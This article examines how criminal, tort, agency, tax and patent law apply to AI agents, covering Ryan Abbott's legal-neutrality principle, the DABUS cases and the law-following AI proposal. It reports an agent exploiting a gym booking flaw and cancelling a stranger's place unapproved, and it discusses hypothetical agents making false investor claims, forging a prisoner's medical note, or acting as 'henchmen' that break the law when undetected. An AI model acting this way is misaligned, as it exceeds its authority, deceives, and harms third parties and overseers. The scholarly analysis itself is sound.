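# Applying human laws to AI agents: equal treatment and liability

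## What it takes for the law to hold someone responsible

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and law, equal treatment means that the law should judge conduct by the same rules whether a human or an AI performs it. The idea has become pressing because of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing, buying or running code with little step-by-step human direction. Some of what agents do would be unlawful if a human did it. But an agent is not a person whom a court can command or punish, and under most laws the outcome depends on what the wrongdoer knew, intended or should have foreseen.

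Both obstacles arise in a small Australian case from August 2026. A man whom ABC News called Andrew had asked his AI agent to book his gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent exploited a weakness in the booking software to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked for a better position on a waiting list, and the agent cancelled a stranger's place. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent reported that it had tried this on the person at the head of the list "and it actually went through", so Andrew had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to put the stranger back, but it could not. The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, and many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026),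 the government's cyber-security agency, still issued a public notice about the case, pointing out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

Suppose a human assistant had done the same. Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to modify computer data without authority if the person knows the change is unauthorised and is at least reckless about whether it impairs the data or someone's access to it. An assistant who deletes a stranger's booking through a flaw in the software, then reports that the trick worked, seems to fit this offence. Andrew would share the guilt if he had told the assistant to do it, but probably not if he had only asked to move up the list.

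If an AI agent takes the assistant's place, most elements of the offence are still present, but no single person has all of them. Nobody can charge software with an offence. Andrew is a person, but on his account he learned of the cancellation only after it had happened, so he lacked the knowledge that the offence requires. The company that trained the underlying model had presumably never heard of the gym.

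### The parts of a legal wrong

Under criminal law the state punishes offenders, and under private law victims sue for compensation. The two differ a good deal, and both vary between countries, but a prosecutor or claimant usually has to prove the same few things.

The law can hold someone responsible only if they had a duty. Some duties, such as the ban on tampering with other people's data, bind everyone. Others depend on a relationship, above all in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. There, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that an AI system cannot owe a duty, because only a legal person can: a human, a company or another body that the law gives both rights and duties. The search for someone who owed a duty therefore moves to the people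 behind the system: the developer who trained the model, the deployer who put it to work in a service, and the user who gave it a task.

It is often unclear what duties each party involved with an AI system owes. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a medical example. A healthcare provider that uses an AI system for diagnosis very likely owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have had little say in how the system works. The firm that prepared the training data may have shaped the system a great deal but had no contact with patients. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology, gave a partial answer. According to Burges Salmon's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm,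 as will the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable, at least for uses that it could not foresee or that others failed to test.

The next requirement is an act, or a failure to act where the law required one. The human assistant clearly acted, since the assistant pressed the keys. Andrew typed a request, and the agent sent the commands that cancelled the booking. If the agent is a tool, its commands are Andrew's act, much as a letter is the act of whoever posts it. That is harder to accept when the tool chose how to carry out the request and its owner found out afterwards. Much depends on this question, but the Law Commission, in an example about an AI system that writes to investors, simply assumes that the company "made" the statements the system sent.

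Human rules about mental state fit AI agents worst. The usual American reference is the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. It has four grades of fault.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was the person's conscious aim | An assistant cancels a stranger's booking to get the stranger off the list |
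| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the result, whether or not they wanted it | An assistant resets the whole list to clear an error, knowing that everyone on it will lose their place |
| Recklessness | The person was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway | An assistant tries an unfamiliar command, aware that it may delete other people's bookings |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk and was not | An assistant runs the command without reading the warning above it |

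Recklessness and negligence also require a gross lapse, meaning conduct well below that of a law-abiding or reasonable person. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code by default requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness.

A prosecutor pursuing Andrew would probably try to prove recklessness. Someone who knows that his agent has already got past one limit, and then asks it to move him up a queue, arguably knows that somebody else may suffer for it. The agent's own message would read like a confession if a human had written it. But the Law Commission notes that the relevant person must have had the required knowledge, so what the AI system "knew" does not count.

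In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, to induce someone to enter an investment agreement. In an example from the Law Commission, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system starts making false claims after learning that they bring in more agreements. No employee reads the messages, so it is hard to say that the company knew of any particular lie. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, which is difficult if the system had tested well. There may be no crime at all, whereas if a salesman had written the same messages, there would be at least one obvious culprit.

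Negligence in private law is easier to establish than criminal negligence. It requires no gross lapse and no finding about anyone's state of mind. The court compares what the defendant did with a standard of care, usually that of a reasonable person in the same position. This is a large part of why proposals to apply human rules to AI agents so often start with private-law negligence.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot, thoroughly tested and with no record of hurting anyone, that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers could argue that they could not have foreseen this. That argument might well fail, because in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that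 anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. The makers might still avoid liability by showing that they had taken every reasonable precaution. The Law Commission also raises the opposite possibility, that if everyone knows AI systems behave unpredictably, every harm they cause is foreseeable.

Scholars disagree about how much trouble this will cause. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the alarm is overdone. Courts already handle medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have helped the patient, and Herbosch argues that American tort law (the law of private wrongs) needs targeted changes, not an overhaul. Similarly, the law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. This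 approach helps less where no one has settled what a careful agent would have done.

Last, there must be a defendant who can pay or whom the state can punish. An AI agent has no money or liberty to lose. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for cases where an AI system causes harm and no person is liable for it. It cautions that people also cause harm for which nobody is liable, which matters for equal treatment. If a human assistant had deleted the stranger's place on the gym waiting list by honest mistake, the stranger would have had little to sue for, because negligence law mainly compensates injury and damaged property.

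### From the act to someone else's wallet

Victims often sue someone other than the individual who did the harm, usually because the other party has more money. Several legal doctrines allow this, and they differ quite a lot in what must be true of the individual who acted.

Vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior* in American law, makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A court normally has to find that an employee committed a wrong before it can hold the employer liable. This requirement prevents vicarious liability from covering the actions of AI agents. Pinsent Masons reported that the Taskforce's draft statement started from the premise that an AI has no legal personality in English law. Without legal personality, an AI owes no duties and so cannot commit a wrong for which the employer would be liable.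 An employer may still be liable under a non-delegable duty, which a person cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce's final statement expanded on how non-delegable duties bear on AI harms.

Even if courts treated agents as employees, victims might not gain much. The Australian law firm Mallesons notes in *Agentic AI* that employers are generally not liable for an employee who goes off "on a frolic of their own". A company could argue that the more bizarrely its agent behaved, the less the company should pay. Andrew's version of that argument would be weak, because cancelling a rival's place was a way of doing the task he had set.

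The law held principals responsible for their agents before software existed, and the legal term "agent" is often confused with the computing term, which means a program that takes actions towards a goal. In law, agency is a relationship between two persons in which a principal shows that it wants an agent to act on its behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The principal is then responsible for what the agent does within its actual authority, or within the authority it appears to outsiders to have.

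An AI agent does not meet these conditions. It cannot make agreements or hold property, as the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, and programming it to behave dutifully does not give it a legal duty. A legal agent also owes its principal undivided loyalty, but an AI agent is steered at once by the model's trainer, its host, the developer who built it into a product and the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that a developer has quietly set up to favour shops that share their revenue. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible candidate for the legal agent is the company providing the service, which would then bear full responsibility for what its AI does. Mallesons similarly advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for their AI agents' acts.

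Suing the principal for his own negligence is simpler, because the claimant does not have to show that the agent did anything wrong. The claimant says that Andrew was careless in giving an agent a goal, a login and no supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a human approve what they do, particularly where other users may be affected. A court could well consult such guidance when setting the standard of care. The booking company might also be accused of negligence, since its system reportedly did not check who was cancelling whose booking. Negligence is harder to argue against the model's developer because, as Axios notes, norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still developing.

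Product liability makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. In English and Scottish law, it developed from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the person who drank it. European countries went further in the 1980s, partly to place responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it, according to the Law Commission. A European Union directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier to claim for defective AI software. American courts distinguish between manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, and design defects, where the design itself is at fault. This distinction is hard to apply to AI, and Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The classification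 matters because a producer is generally liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while liability for a design defect often depends on what was reasonable.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Animals are the traditional example. If a Pomeranian bites you, you sue its owner (interview in the Harvard Gazette, 2026), and nobody asks what the dog intended or whether it broke a duty. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme based on this comparison by three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them, from Pomeranians (low risk, clear owner) to wolves (high risk, no owner). The scheme does not make every owner strictly liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told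 Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Strict liability would also depart from equal treatment, since an agent's owner would be liable even where a careful human doing the same thing would have done no wrong.

### Three claims that people run together

Treating AI agents like humans under the law can mean several things. The mildest is that if cancelling the stranger's place would have been unlawful for a human assistant, it should also be unlawful when an agent does it, and some human or company should answer for it. This requires nothing of the agent, because a court can compare the agent's conduct with that of an imaginary human and hold Andrew or a developer liable.

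A stronger claim is that the AI itself owes duties, so that the agent, and not merely its owner, can break the law. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors defend a version of this in which an AI is a "legal actor" that can owe duties without holding rights. An even stronger claim is that an AI should be a legal person, able to own money, sue and be sued, as a company can. Someone can accept the mildest claim, that an outcome should be the same, without accepting either of these, so objections to AI personhood don't refute it.

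Whichever claim is in play, a case about an AI agent comes down to four questions.

1. Which human rule applies? At the gym, probably the offence of modifying data without authority, and perhaps the booking system's terms of use.
2. Whose act was it? Andrew asked, the agent sent the commands, and a developer built the model that produced them.
3. How does a court judge fault? It can look at what Andrew knew and how careful he was, or at what a human in the agent's position would have known, and the two may give opposite answers.
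4. Who pays? The candidates are Andrew, the companies behind the agent, the booking company that left the hole open, and the stranger, who bears the loss if none of the others does.

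## Ryan Abbott's principle of AI legal neutrality

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, proposes equal treatment as a general policy for lawmakers. He calls it AI legal neutrality, meaning that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". He applies it to tax, accidents, intellectual property and criminal law, though he doubts that punishing an AI is worthwhile yet.

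Abbott's argument for neutrality is economic. A hospital can sometimes choose between a doctor and a diagnostic system, and a taxi company between a driver and driving software. If the law makes one option cheaper for reasons unrelated to how well it does the job, some buyers will pick the worse one. The public then suffers more accidents, lower productivity or fewer inventions. In his view, American tax law favours the machine, while accident law and patent law favour the human.

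Abbott holds that AI has no moral claim to rights because it lacks humanlike consciousness and interests, so his principle does not depend on AI deserving them. Companies have no such claim either, and can own property and sign contracts only because that is useful to people. Abbott would accept a similar arrangement for AI if it were also useful to people. For instance, a driverless car could hold its own insurance policy if that helped injured pedestrians.

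Abbott also offers neutrality only as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reason. People may be more efficient than machines at mining in a dangerous pit, but safety can justify sending the machine. An AI may be better at picking military targets, but a government could still refuse to let it decide who dies. According to the Law Gazette's review of *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott concedes that identical treatment would be undesirable. This makes the principle easier to accept but harder to apply, because someone has to decide which differences between humans and machines justify treating them differently.

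### Taxing wages but not machines

Tax is the simplest application. An American employer pays payroll tax on top of most wages, generally at 7.65 percent, and pays none on software. Suppose a clinic can hire a technician for $50,000 or license an AI system that does the same work for $52,000. The technician is cheaper before tax, but payroll tax raises the cost to $53,825. The clinic therefore automates, spending $2,000 more than the technician would have cost without the tax. Abbott (2021), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the real example of an AI system that American regulators have authorised to assess certain eye diseases on its own. A hospital owes payroll tax on an eye doctor's wages but not on its use of this system. Businesses can also take tax deductions for some automation early.

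The comparison somewhat overstates the distortion, because the price of an AI system already includes the taxed wages of the people who built it. But automation can also reduce government revenue. According to Abbott, income and employment taxes bring in almost 90 percent of American federal tax revenue, and business income taxes less than 8 percent. When a restaurant replaces a cashier with a machine, the government loses the payroll tax and the cashier's income tax, and recovers only a little from the restaurant's higher profit. If the cashier soon finds similar work, the loss is temporary.

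Abbott would cut taxes on labour and raise more from corporate profits and capital gains. He does not want a robot tax, which he calls difficult and counterproductive in BRINK's *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?* His proposal is a very large reform to derive from a principle of equal treatment, since abolishing payroll taxes alone would remove about 35 percent of US federal tax revenue. Critics of such plans usually object that capital will move to countries that tax it less, but Abbott thinks they exaggerate the danger for a market as large as the United States.

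### Judging a machine's accidents as if a person had caused them

In accident law, the bias is against the machine. A driver who hits a child is liable only if negligent, but if driving software hits the child, its maker may be strictly liable for a defective product. Abbott thinks this makes automation too expensive in the cases where it would save lives. He had proposed an alternative in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018).

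Abbott explains the principle with accidents involving a crane. If an operator misjudges the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passer-by, the operator is liable for negligence, and the employer may be too. If the operator does everything right and the crane tips over because of a flaw, the manufacturer and retailer are strictly liable. If a computer runs the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place, courts would treat the accident as a product defect, like the crane that tipped over. Abbott thinks it is more like the careless operator's accident, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same mistake.

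Under his proposal, a court would go through four steps.

1. The court checks that the computer was doing a task that a person could reasonably have done, and was choosing for itself how to do it. The driving software in a taxi qualifies, even if the taxi company never employed a driver. The engine does not, since no person could take its place. It makes no difference whether the software follows fixed rules or learned its behaviour from data.
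2. The manufacturer must prove that the computer is, more likely than not, safer on average than a person. If it fails, strict product liability still applies.
3. If it succeeds, the court looks at what the computer did and asks whether a reasonable person would have done the same. The quality of the design is beside the point, and so is whatever the computer was "thinking".
4. If the act was negligent, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain pay. A human who shares the blame, say by watching a film while the software fails to detect a truck, may have to pay too.

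To decide whether a machine is safer than people on average, Abbott would compare them across all accidents, not just accidents like the one before the court. A driverless car might have fewer collisions than people overall but be worse at avoiding white cars. If it hit a white car, the court would still apply negligence, but the victim would often win, because a machine that is worse than people at some part of the task will tend to fall below the standard of a reasonable person there.

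Claimants could challenge the manufacturer's figures. If Tesla had predicted one death for every 200 million miles and the claimants showed one for every 50 million, strict liability would apply again. Abbott admits that manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate, and trusts the claimants' lawyers to expose them. Trials could be expensive, because a pedestrian with a broken leg might have to contest the crash statistics of an entire fleet before the court considered the accident. Abbott's third step is more practical. In his book's chapter *Reasonable Robots* (2020), he argues that testing the activity is simpler to administer than testing the design.

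The proposal is also less neutral than its name suggests. A human who drives badly still has the benefit of the negligence standard, but a program that drives worse than people does not. This difference follows from Abbott's aim of reducing accidents, but it means he is not simply applying one rule to the same behaviour.

### What the two rules cost

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of rule matters. In a year, human drivers on certain routes have 10 crashes, 4 of them negligent, and each crash causes $100,000 of harm. An AI driving the same routes has 5 crashes, each causing the same harm. Courts applying the human standard to the AI would find 2 of its crashes negligent, the same share as for the human drivers.

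| Who drives, and under which rule | Crashes | Total harm | Drivers or maker pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, negligence | 10 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| AI, strict liability | 5 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| AI, negligence | 5 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Under strict liability, the AI does half the harm, yet its maker pays $100,000 more than the human drivers. If all other costs are equal and prices reflect liability costs, a taxi company will keep its human drivers, and there will be 5 more crashes a year. The AI would have to cause fewer than 4 crashes to be cheaper. In general, if humans cause *H* crashes and a share *s* of them is negligent, an AI under strict liability must cause fewer than *s* × *H* crashes to be cheaper. Under negligence, with the same share at fault, it only has to cause fewer than *H* crashes, which is what Abbott wants.

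The example's assumptions favor his argument, though. The claimant must still prove a defect, and a reasonable design may not count as one, so the maker would probably pay for fewer than 5 crashes. The gap between the two rules may therefore be much smaller than in the table. The example also assumes an equal share of fault, which may not hold. Driving software does not drink or send text messages, and its remaining crashes may come from strange errors that no competent driver would make. If a reasonable person would have avoided all 5 crashes, the maker pays $500,000 under either rule.

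Strict liability also has advantages. The maker bears the whole cost of the activity, so it saves $100,000 for each crash it prevents. Under negligence, a maker that has eliminated its 2 negligent crashes pays nothing for the other 3, so liability gives it no reason to prevent them. Fares will also be too low, since they need to cover only $200,000 of the $500,000 of harm. If low fares led people to take twice as many trips, there would be 10 crashes again.

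The victims of the 3 blameless crashes get nothing from the maker. Abbott's answer is insurance. He grants that businesses may be better placed to buy it, but points out that consumers can too, particularly for cars. He adds that too much spending on safety can make products unaffordable, and that regulators can set minimum standards where liability is too weak. Insurance is a reasonable answer for a motorist, but less so for a pedestrian who has no policy and gains nothing from the taxi company's lower costs.

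Neutrality alone does not favour negligence either, because a legislature could also make human drivers strictly liable. In the example, the human drivers would then pay $1,000,000 and the AI's maker $500,000, matching the harm each does, and every victim would receive compensation. The case for negligence therefore needs another justification, such as the disruption of changing the rule for every human driver.

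### When the machine sets the standard

Abbott expects human drivers to end up close to strict liability. Once machines are much safer than people, and people can practically use them instead, he thinks courts should judge people by what the machine would have done. He calls this the reasonable robot standard. Today, a driver who cannot stop at night when a child runs into the road would probably not be liable. Under Abbott's standard, she would be liable if an AI would have stopped in time. He considers this change more important than the switch to negligence for machines.

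There is a precedent in the reasonable person standard, under which courts already hold clumsy people liable for accidents that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided, even if they did their best. Abbott argues that everyone is clumsy compared with a good enough machine. He would still let people drive, but in The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, he says that someone who chooses to drive when a far safer AI is available should pay for any injuries that result. Eventually courts would also judge machines by the standard of other machines. That would restore some of the incentive to improve that the negligence rule takes away from makers, but only after the standard had moved beyond human ability.

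Other scholars of accident law see less need for a new scheme. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can keep conventional liability but make it easier to establish fault when a robot causes an accident. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think the standard should depend on the setting, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation each governing some AI harms.

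Abbott's scheme suits driving unusually well because crashes per mile can be counted for both humans and machines. An AI agent that books, buys and writes code has no single task on which to compare it with a person. The maker of the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking would have to prove it safer than a human assistant, but nobody keeps figures on how often human assistants do this. The test of the act is easier to apply to agents, since a reasonable assistant would not have cancelled the booking. But Abbott told BRINK that a driverless car's manufacturer should pay rather than its owner, because the manufacturer can insure against accidents and improve the product. By the same reasoning, the agent's developer, who knew nothing of the booking, would have to pay rather than the man who asked for a better position in the queue.

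### The DABUS cases

Abbott has tested his principle in patent cases. Most patent systems require an application to name an inventor, usually a human. If a machine produces an invention and no human contributes enough to count as its inventor, there may be nobody to name. According to Abbott, Siemens reported in 2019 that it had been unable to file patent applications for several inventions for this reason. JURIST's *A Review of "The Reasonable Robot"* reports him as saying that companies instead keep the invention secret, or humans take credit for the machine's work.

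Abbott would name the AI as the inventor and give the patent to the AI's owner. Owners would then have a reason to build and use inventive machines, and the public would know where the invention came from. To test the idea, Abbott and a team of patent lawyers set up the Artificial Inventor Project. They filed patent applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing beacon, listing DABUS, an AI system created by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, as the inventor.

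They lost almost everywhere. A British hearing officer refused the applications in December 2019, according to the National Archives' *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. He held that DABUS was not a person and that, in any case, owning it would not have entitled Thaler to its inventions. Thaler then lost in the High Court, in a divided Court of Appeal and in a unanimous Supreme Court, according to Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*. In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*.

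South Africa did grant a patent, but apparently only because its patent office does not examine the substance of applications, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor*. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision. Australia's top court then ended the case, according to Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*.

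Two days after the British Supreme Court ruled against him, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor on a related application, while still acknowledging that DABUS had conceived the invention. A hearing officer refused this "latest change of mind", and in 2025 the High Court also ruled against Thaler, as The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) explains. The German courts, by contrast, allowed an application that named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS. Thaler told R&D World, in *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, that nobody had asked him whether this description was correct, and that DABUS "is not a prompting system".

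The latest case is in Canada, where the Patent Appeal Board recommended in 2025 that the Commissioner of Patents refuse Thaler's application because an AI system is not an inventor under Canadian law. Thaler appealed to the Federal Court on 5 December 2025 (Elmallah, Reingold and Burns, 2025, *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent*). He argues that the Commissioner misread the statute. A ruling was expected in 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada*. Thaler's parallel attempt to win American copyright for a work that listed his software as author ended when the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case, Holland & Knight reported in March 2026.

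These defeats are weak evidence about whether neutrality is good policy, because the courts were mostly deciding what "inventor" means in statutes that legislators wrote with humans in mind. Abbott complained to The Breaker that some judges stuck too closely to the text and ignored the purpose of patent law. According to Abbott, the British Supreme Court said that any change was a matter for Parliament.

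Companies, meanwhile, name humans as the inventors. According to Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026), the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine announced that its generative AI platform had discovered a promising drug for pulmonary fibrosis, but its patent application lists five human inventors and does not mention AI. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* accepts that humans doubtless had some role in the invention, but cites Insilico's own research as evidence that AI had a substantial one. Abbott warns that courts could invalidate patents if the people named on them are not the real inventors.

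The US Patent and Trademark Office tried to reduce the problem in November 2025 with guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, but judges do not have to follow it. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a law firm's alert, warns that if one part of an invention has no human inventor, that could invalidate the whole patent, including the parts humans invented.

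### Carys Craig's criticism and Abbott's replies

The legal scholar Carys Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, finds neutrality interesting but potentially dangerous as a default. Abbott compares one human with one machine doing the same thing and infers that the same rule should apply. Craig regards this as a false equivalence, because lawmakers wrote the human rule for a purpose and for people in particular relationships to one another. Both the purpose and the relationships may change when a machine takes over the task, even if its output looks identical.

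The crash example illustrates her point. Two motorists impose roughly similar risks on each other, so it seems fair that each should pay only for carelessness. A company with thousands of driverless taxis imposes risks on every pedestrian in a city, but pedestrians impose no comparable risk on it. The company also has the crash data and the lawyers. A court that only asks whether the car drove as a reasonable person would have driven ignores these differences in risk and resources.

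Craig would keep the idea of neutrality but define it by the law's objectives, which should stay the same as technology changes. The rules for humans and machines may differ if that serves those objectives better. In *The AI-Copyright Challenge* (2022), a chapter in a handbook that Abbott edited, she concludes from this that AI-generated works should not have copyright. Abbott also starts from neutrality but concludes that they should. Craig also warns, in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, that turning to copyright law to protect creators from AI may satisfy a few powerful stakeholders and harm more vulnerable people.

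Abbott had anticipated some of this in his book's last chapter, *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality* (2020), which argues that the principle is coherent even though it allows lawmakers to treat AI and people differently and sometimes conflicts with other goals. He replied to Craig and other commentators in *Rational Robots* (2022) and has since defended the principle in interviews.

The Breaker asked Abbott for the best argument against AI inventors. One he discussed was that a company such as Google might build the best inventing machine and patent everything. He thinks this would still be a good outcome, because society would get the cure for cancer and patents expire. He answers those who want to reserve inventorship for humans by saying that patents exist to benefit society, not inventors, and that the incentive works just as well on someone who sets up an AI to solve a problem.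 He said much the same about copyright in August 2026. In *If AI does 99% of the work*, Abbott (2026) says that protecting works people make with AI "isn't about protecting a machine" but about creating incentives to produce creative work.

Abbott argues here from the purpose of patent and copyright law, as Craig thinks lawyers should. They disagree about what that purpose is, and they can't settle that by appealing to the principle that the law should not discriminate. Abbott's answer about Google is his least convincing. Craig worries about who holds power as well as how many inventions there are. A patent normally lasts about 20 years, during which Google could decide who gets the cure and at what price.

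## Law-following AI: legal duties placed on the agent itself

Abbott's scheme judges what a machine did but leaves every legal duty with people and companies. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves. It also argues that developers should design agents for high-stakes settings, above all government, to refuse illegal orders.

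A law-following AI would be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but only within the law. Its opposite, an "AI henchman", breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to get away with it. A henchman can still look well behaved. If the principal would have to pay for any fraud the agent commits, a competent henchman avoids frauds that someone is likely to trace. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the same attitude in 1897 in his "bad man", who wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him.

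Earlier writers mostly imagined engineers translating particular rules into code. That can work for a speed limit, but hardly for a duty to take reasonable care. Language models can read the statutes and cases themselves, and have become good at it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. The proposal now depends more on whether an agent will obey the law than on whether it can work out what the law requires.

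O'Keefe and his co-authors do not ask agents to obey every law. They care much more about agents obeying the constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They are also unsure when the requirement should apply to private users' agents, so it might not cover the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking.

### Why government comes first

A company that must pay for its AI agent's wrongs has a reason to choose a law-abiding agent. Governments have a weaker reason, because immunity doctrines protect American states and officials from many lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues use a prison to illustrate this problem.

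Suppose a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the prison pharmacist to stop the medicine. This state has strong immunity, so the prisoner cannot sue it for damages, but he can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. The statute allows claims only against a "person", which an AI is not. The state has no warden to reimburse, and the medical staff did not knowingly do anything wrong, so the prisoner gets no compensation.

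The example leaves out the official who put the agent in charge. A court might find that this official had ignored an obvious danger, though that would be hard to prove. A legislature could also let victims sue the government for what its AI agents do, without imposing any duty on the agents themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could create such a claim against the federal government. But compensation would not restore the victim's eyesight, so there is still a case for an agent that would not have forged the note.

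O'Keefe and colleagues argue, without relying on compensation, that AI agents could make it easier for an elected leader to become a dictator. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. American soldiers even have a legal duty to disobey some unlawful orders. If AI henchmen did these jobs, the leader would not need the people who might have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents to pass a test of how reliably they follow the law before a government could use them in sensitive roles. They compare this to the rules that keep most convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces.

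A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of government. The article takes no firm position on this but gives reasons to doubt it. Citizens would miss out on cheaper and faster services, officials may need AI to supervise the AI that companies use, and rival states may use AI agents in government anyway.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to the workshop proceedings, they disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies. Some were optimistic, while others pointed out that insurers will bear much of the cost, and that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies more secure. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

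### Giving the law something to command

O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that no laws currently apply to AI agents, because the law imposes duties only on persons. Telling an AI to follow the law is therefore "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'". If Congress told developers to build agents that follow the law, their engineers would still have to ask which laws those agents should follow.

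O'Keefe considers two solutions. Under the as-if-human test, which he calls the "Fictive Approach", an AI breaks the law if it does something that would be unlawful for a human to do. Under the "Actual Approach", the law actually imposes duties on the agent, so "this AI committed fraud" can be true in the same sense as "Jane Doe committed fraud". The agent is then a "legal actor", with duties but no rights.

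A person in a coma has rights but hardly any duties. Having duties without rights is rarer, and the only historical example that O'Keefe and colleagues give is slavery, which they reject as a model. They argue that an AI agent can bear duties because it can reason about the law and change its behaviour to comply. A knife can do neither, so we blame the person who used it. But if a knife could sense that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

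Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks this is the easiest part of the proposal to put into practice. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and associations of flat owners, which have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. An AI agent with its own assets could pay fines and damages in the same way. The comparison helps less with whose act it was than with who pays. An investment fund acts only through human managers, so in practice a duty on the fund is a command to them, whereas a duty on an AI agent would be a command to the software.

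The as-if-human test avoids these difficulties because it needs no new kind of legal entity. It also fits ordinary speech, since someone who says that a chatbot infringed copyright probably means only that a person who did the same would have infringed it. Lawyers already reason this way about the British king when they call his acts lawful or unlawful, even though nobody can prosecute him. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that California and New York use the test to define certain risks in their AI safety statutes.

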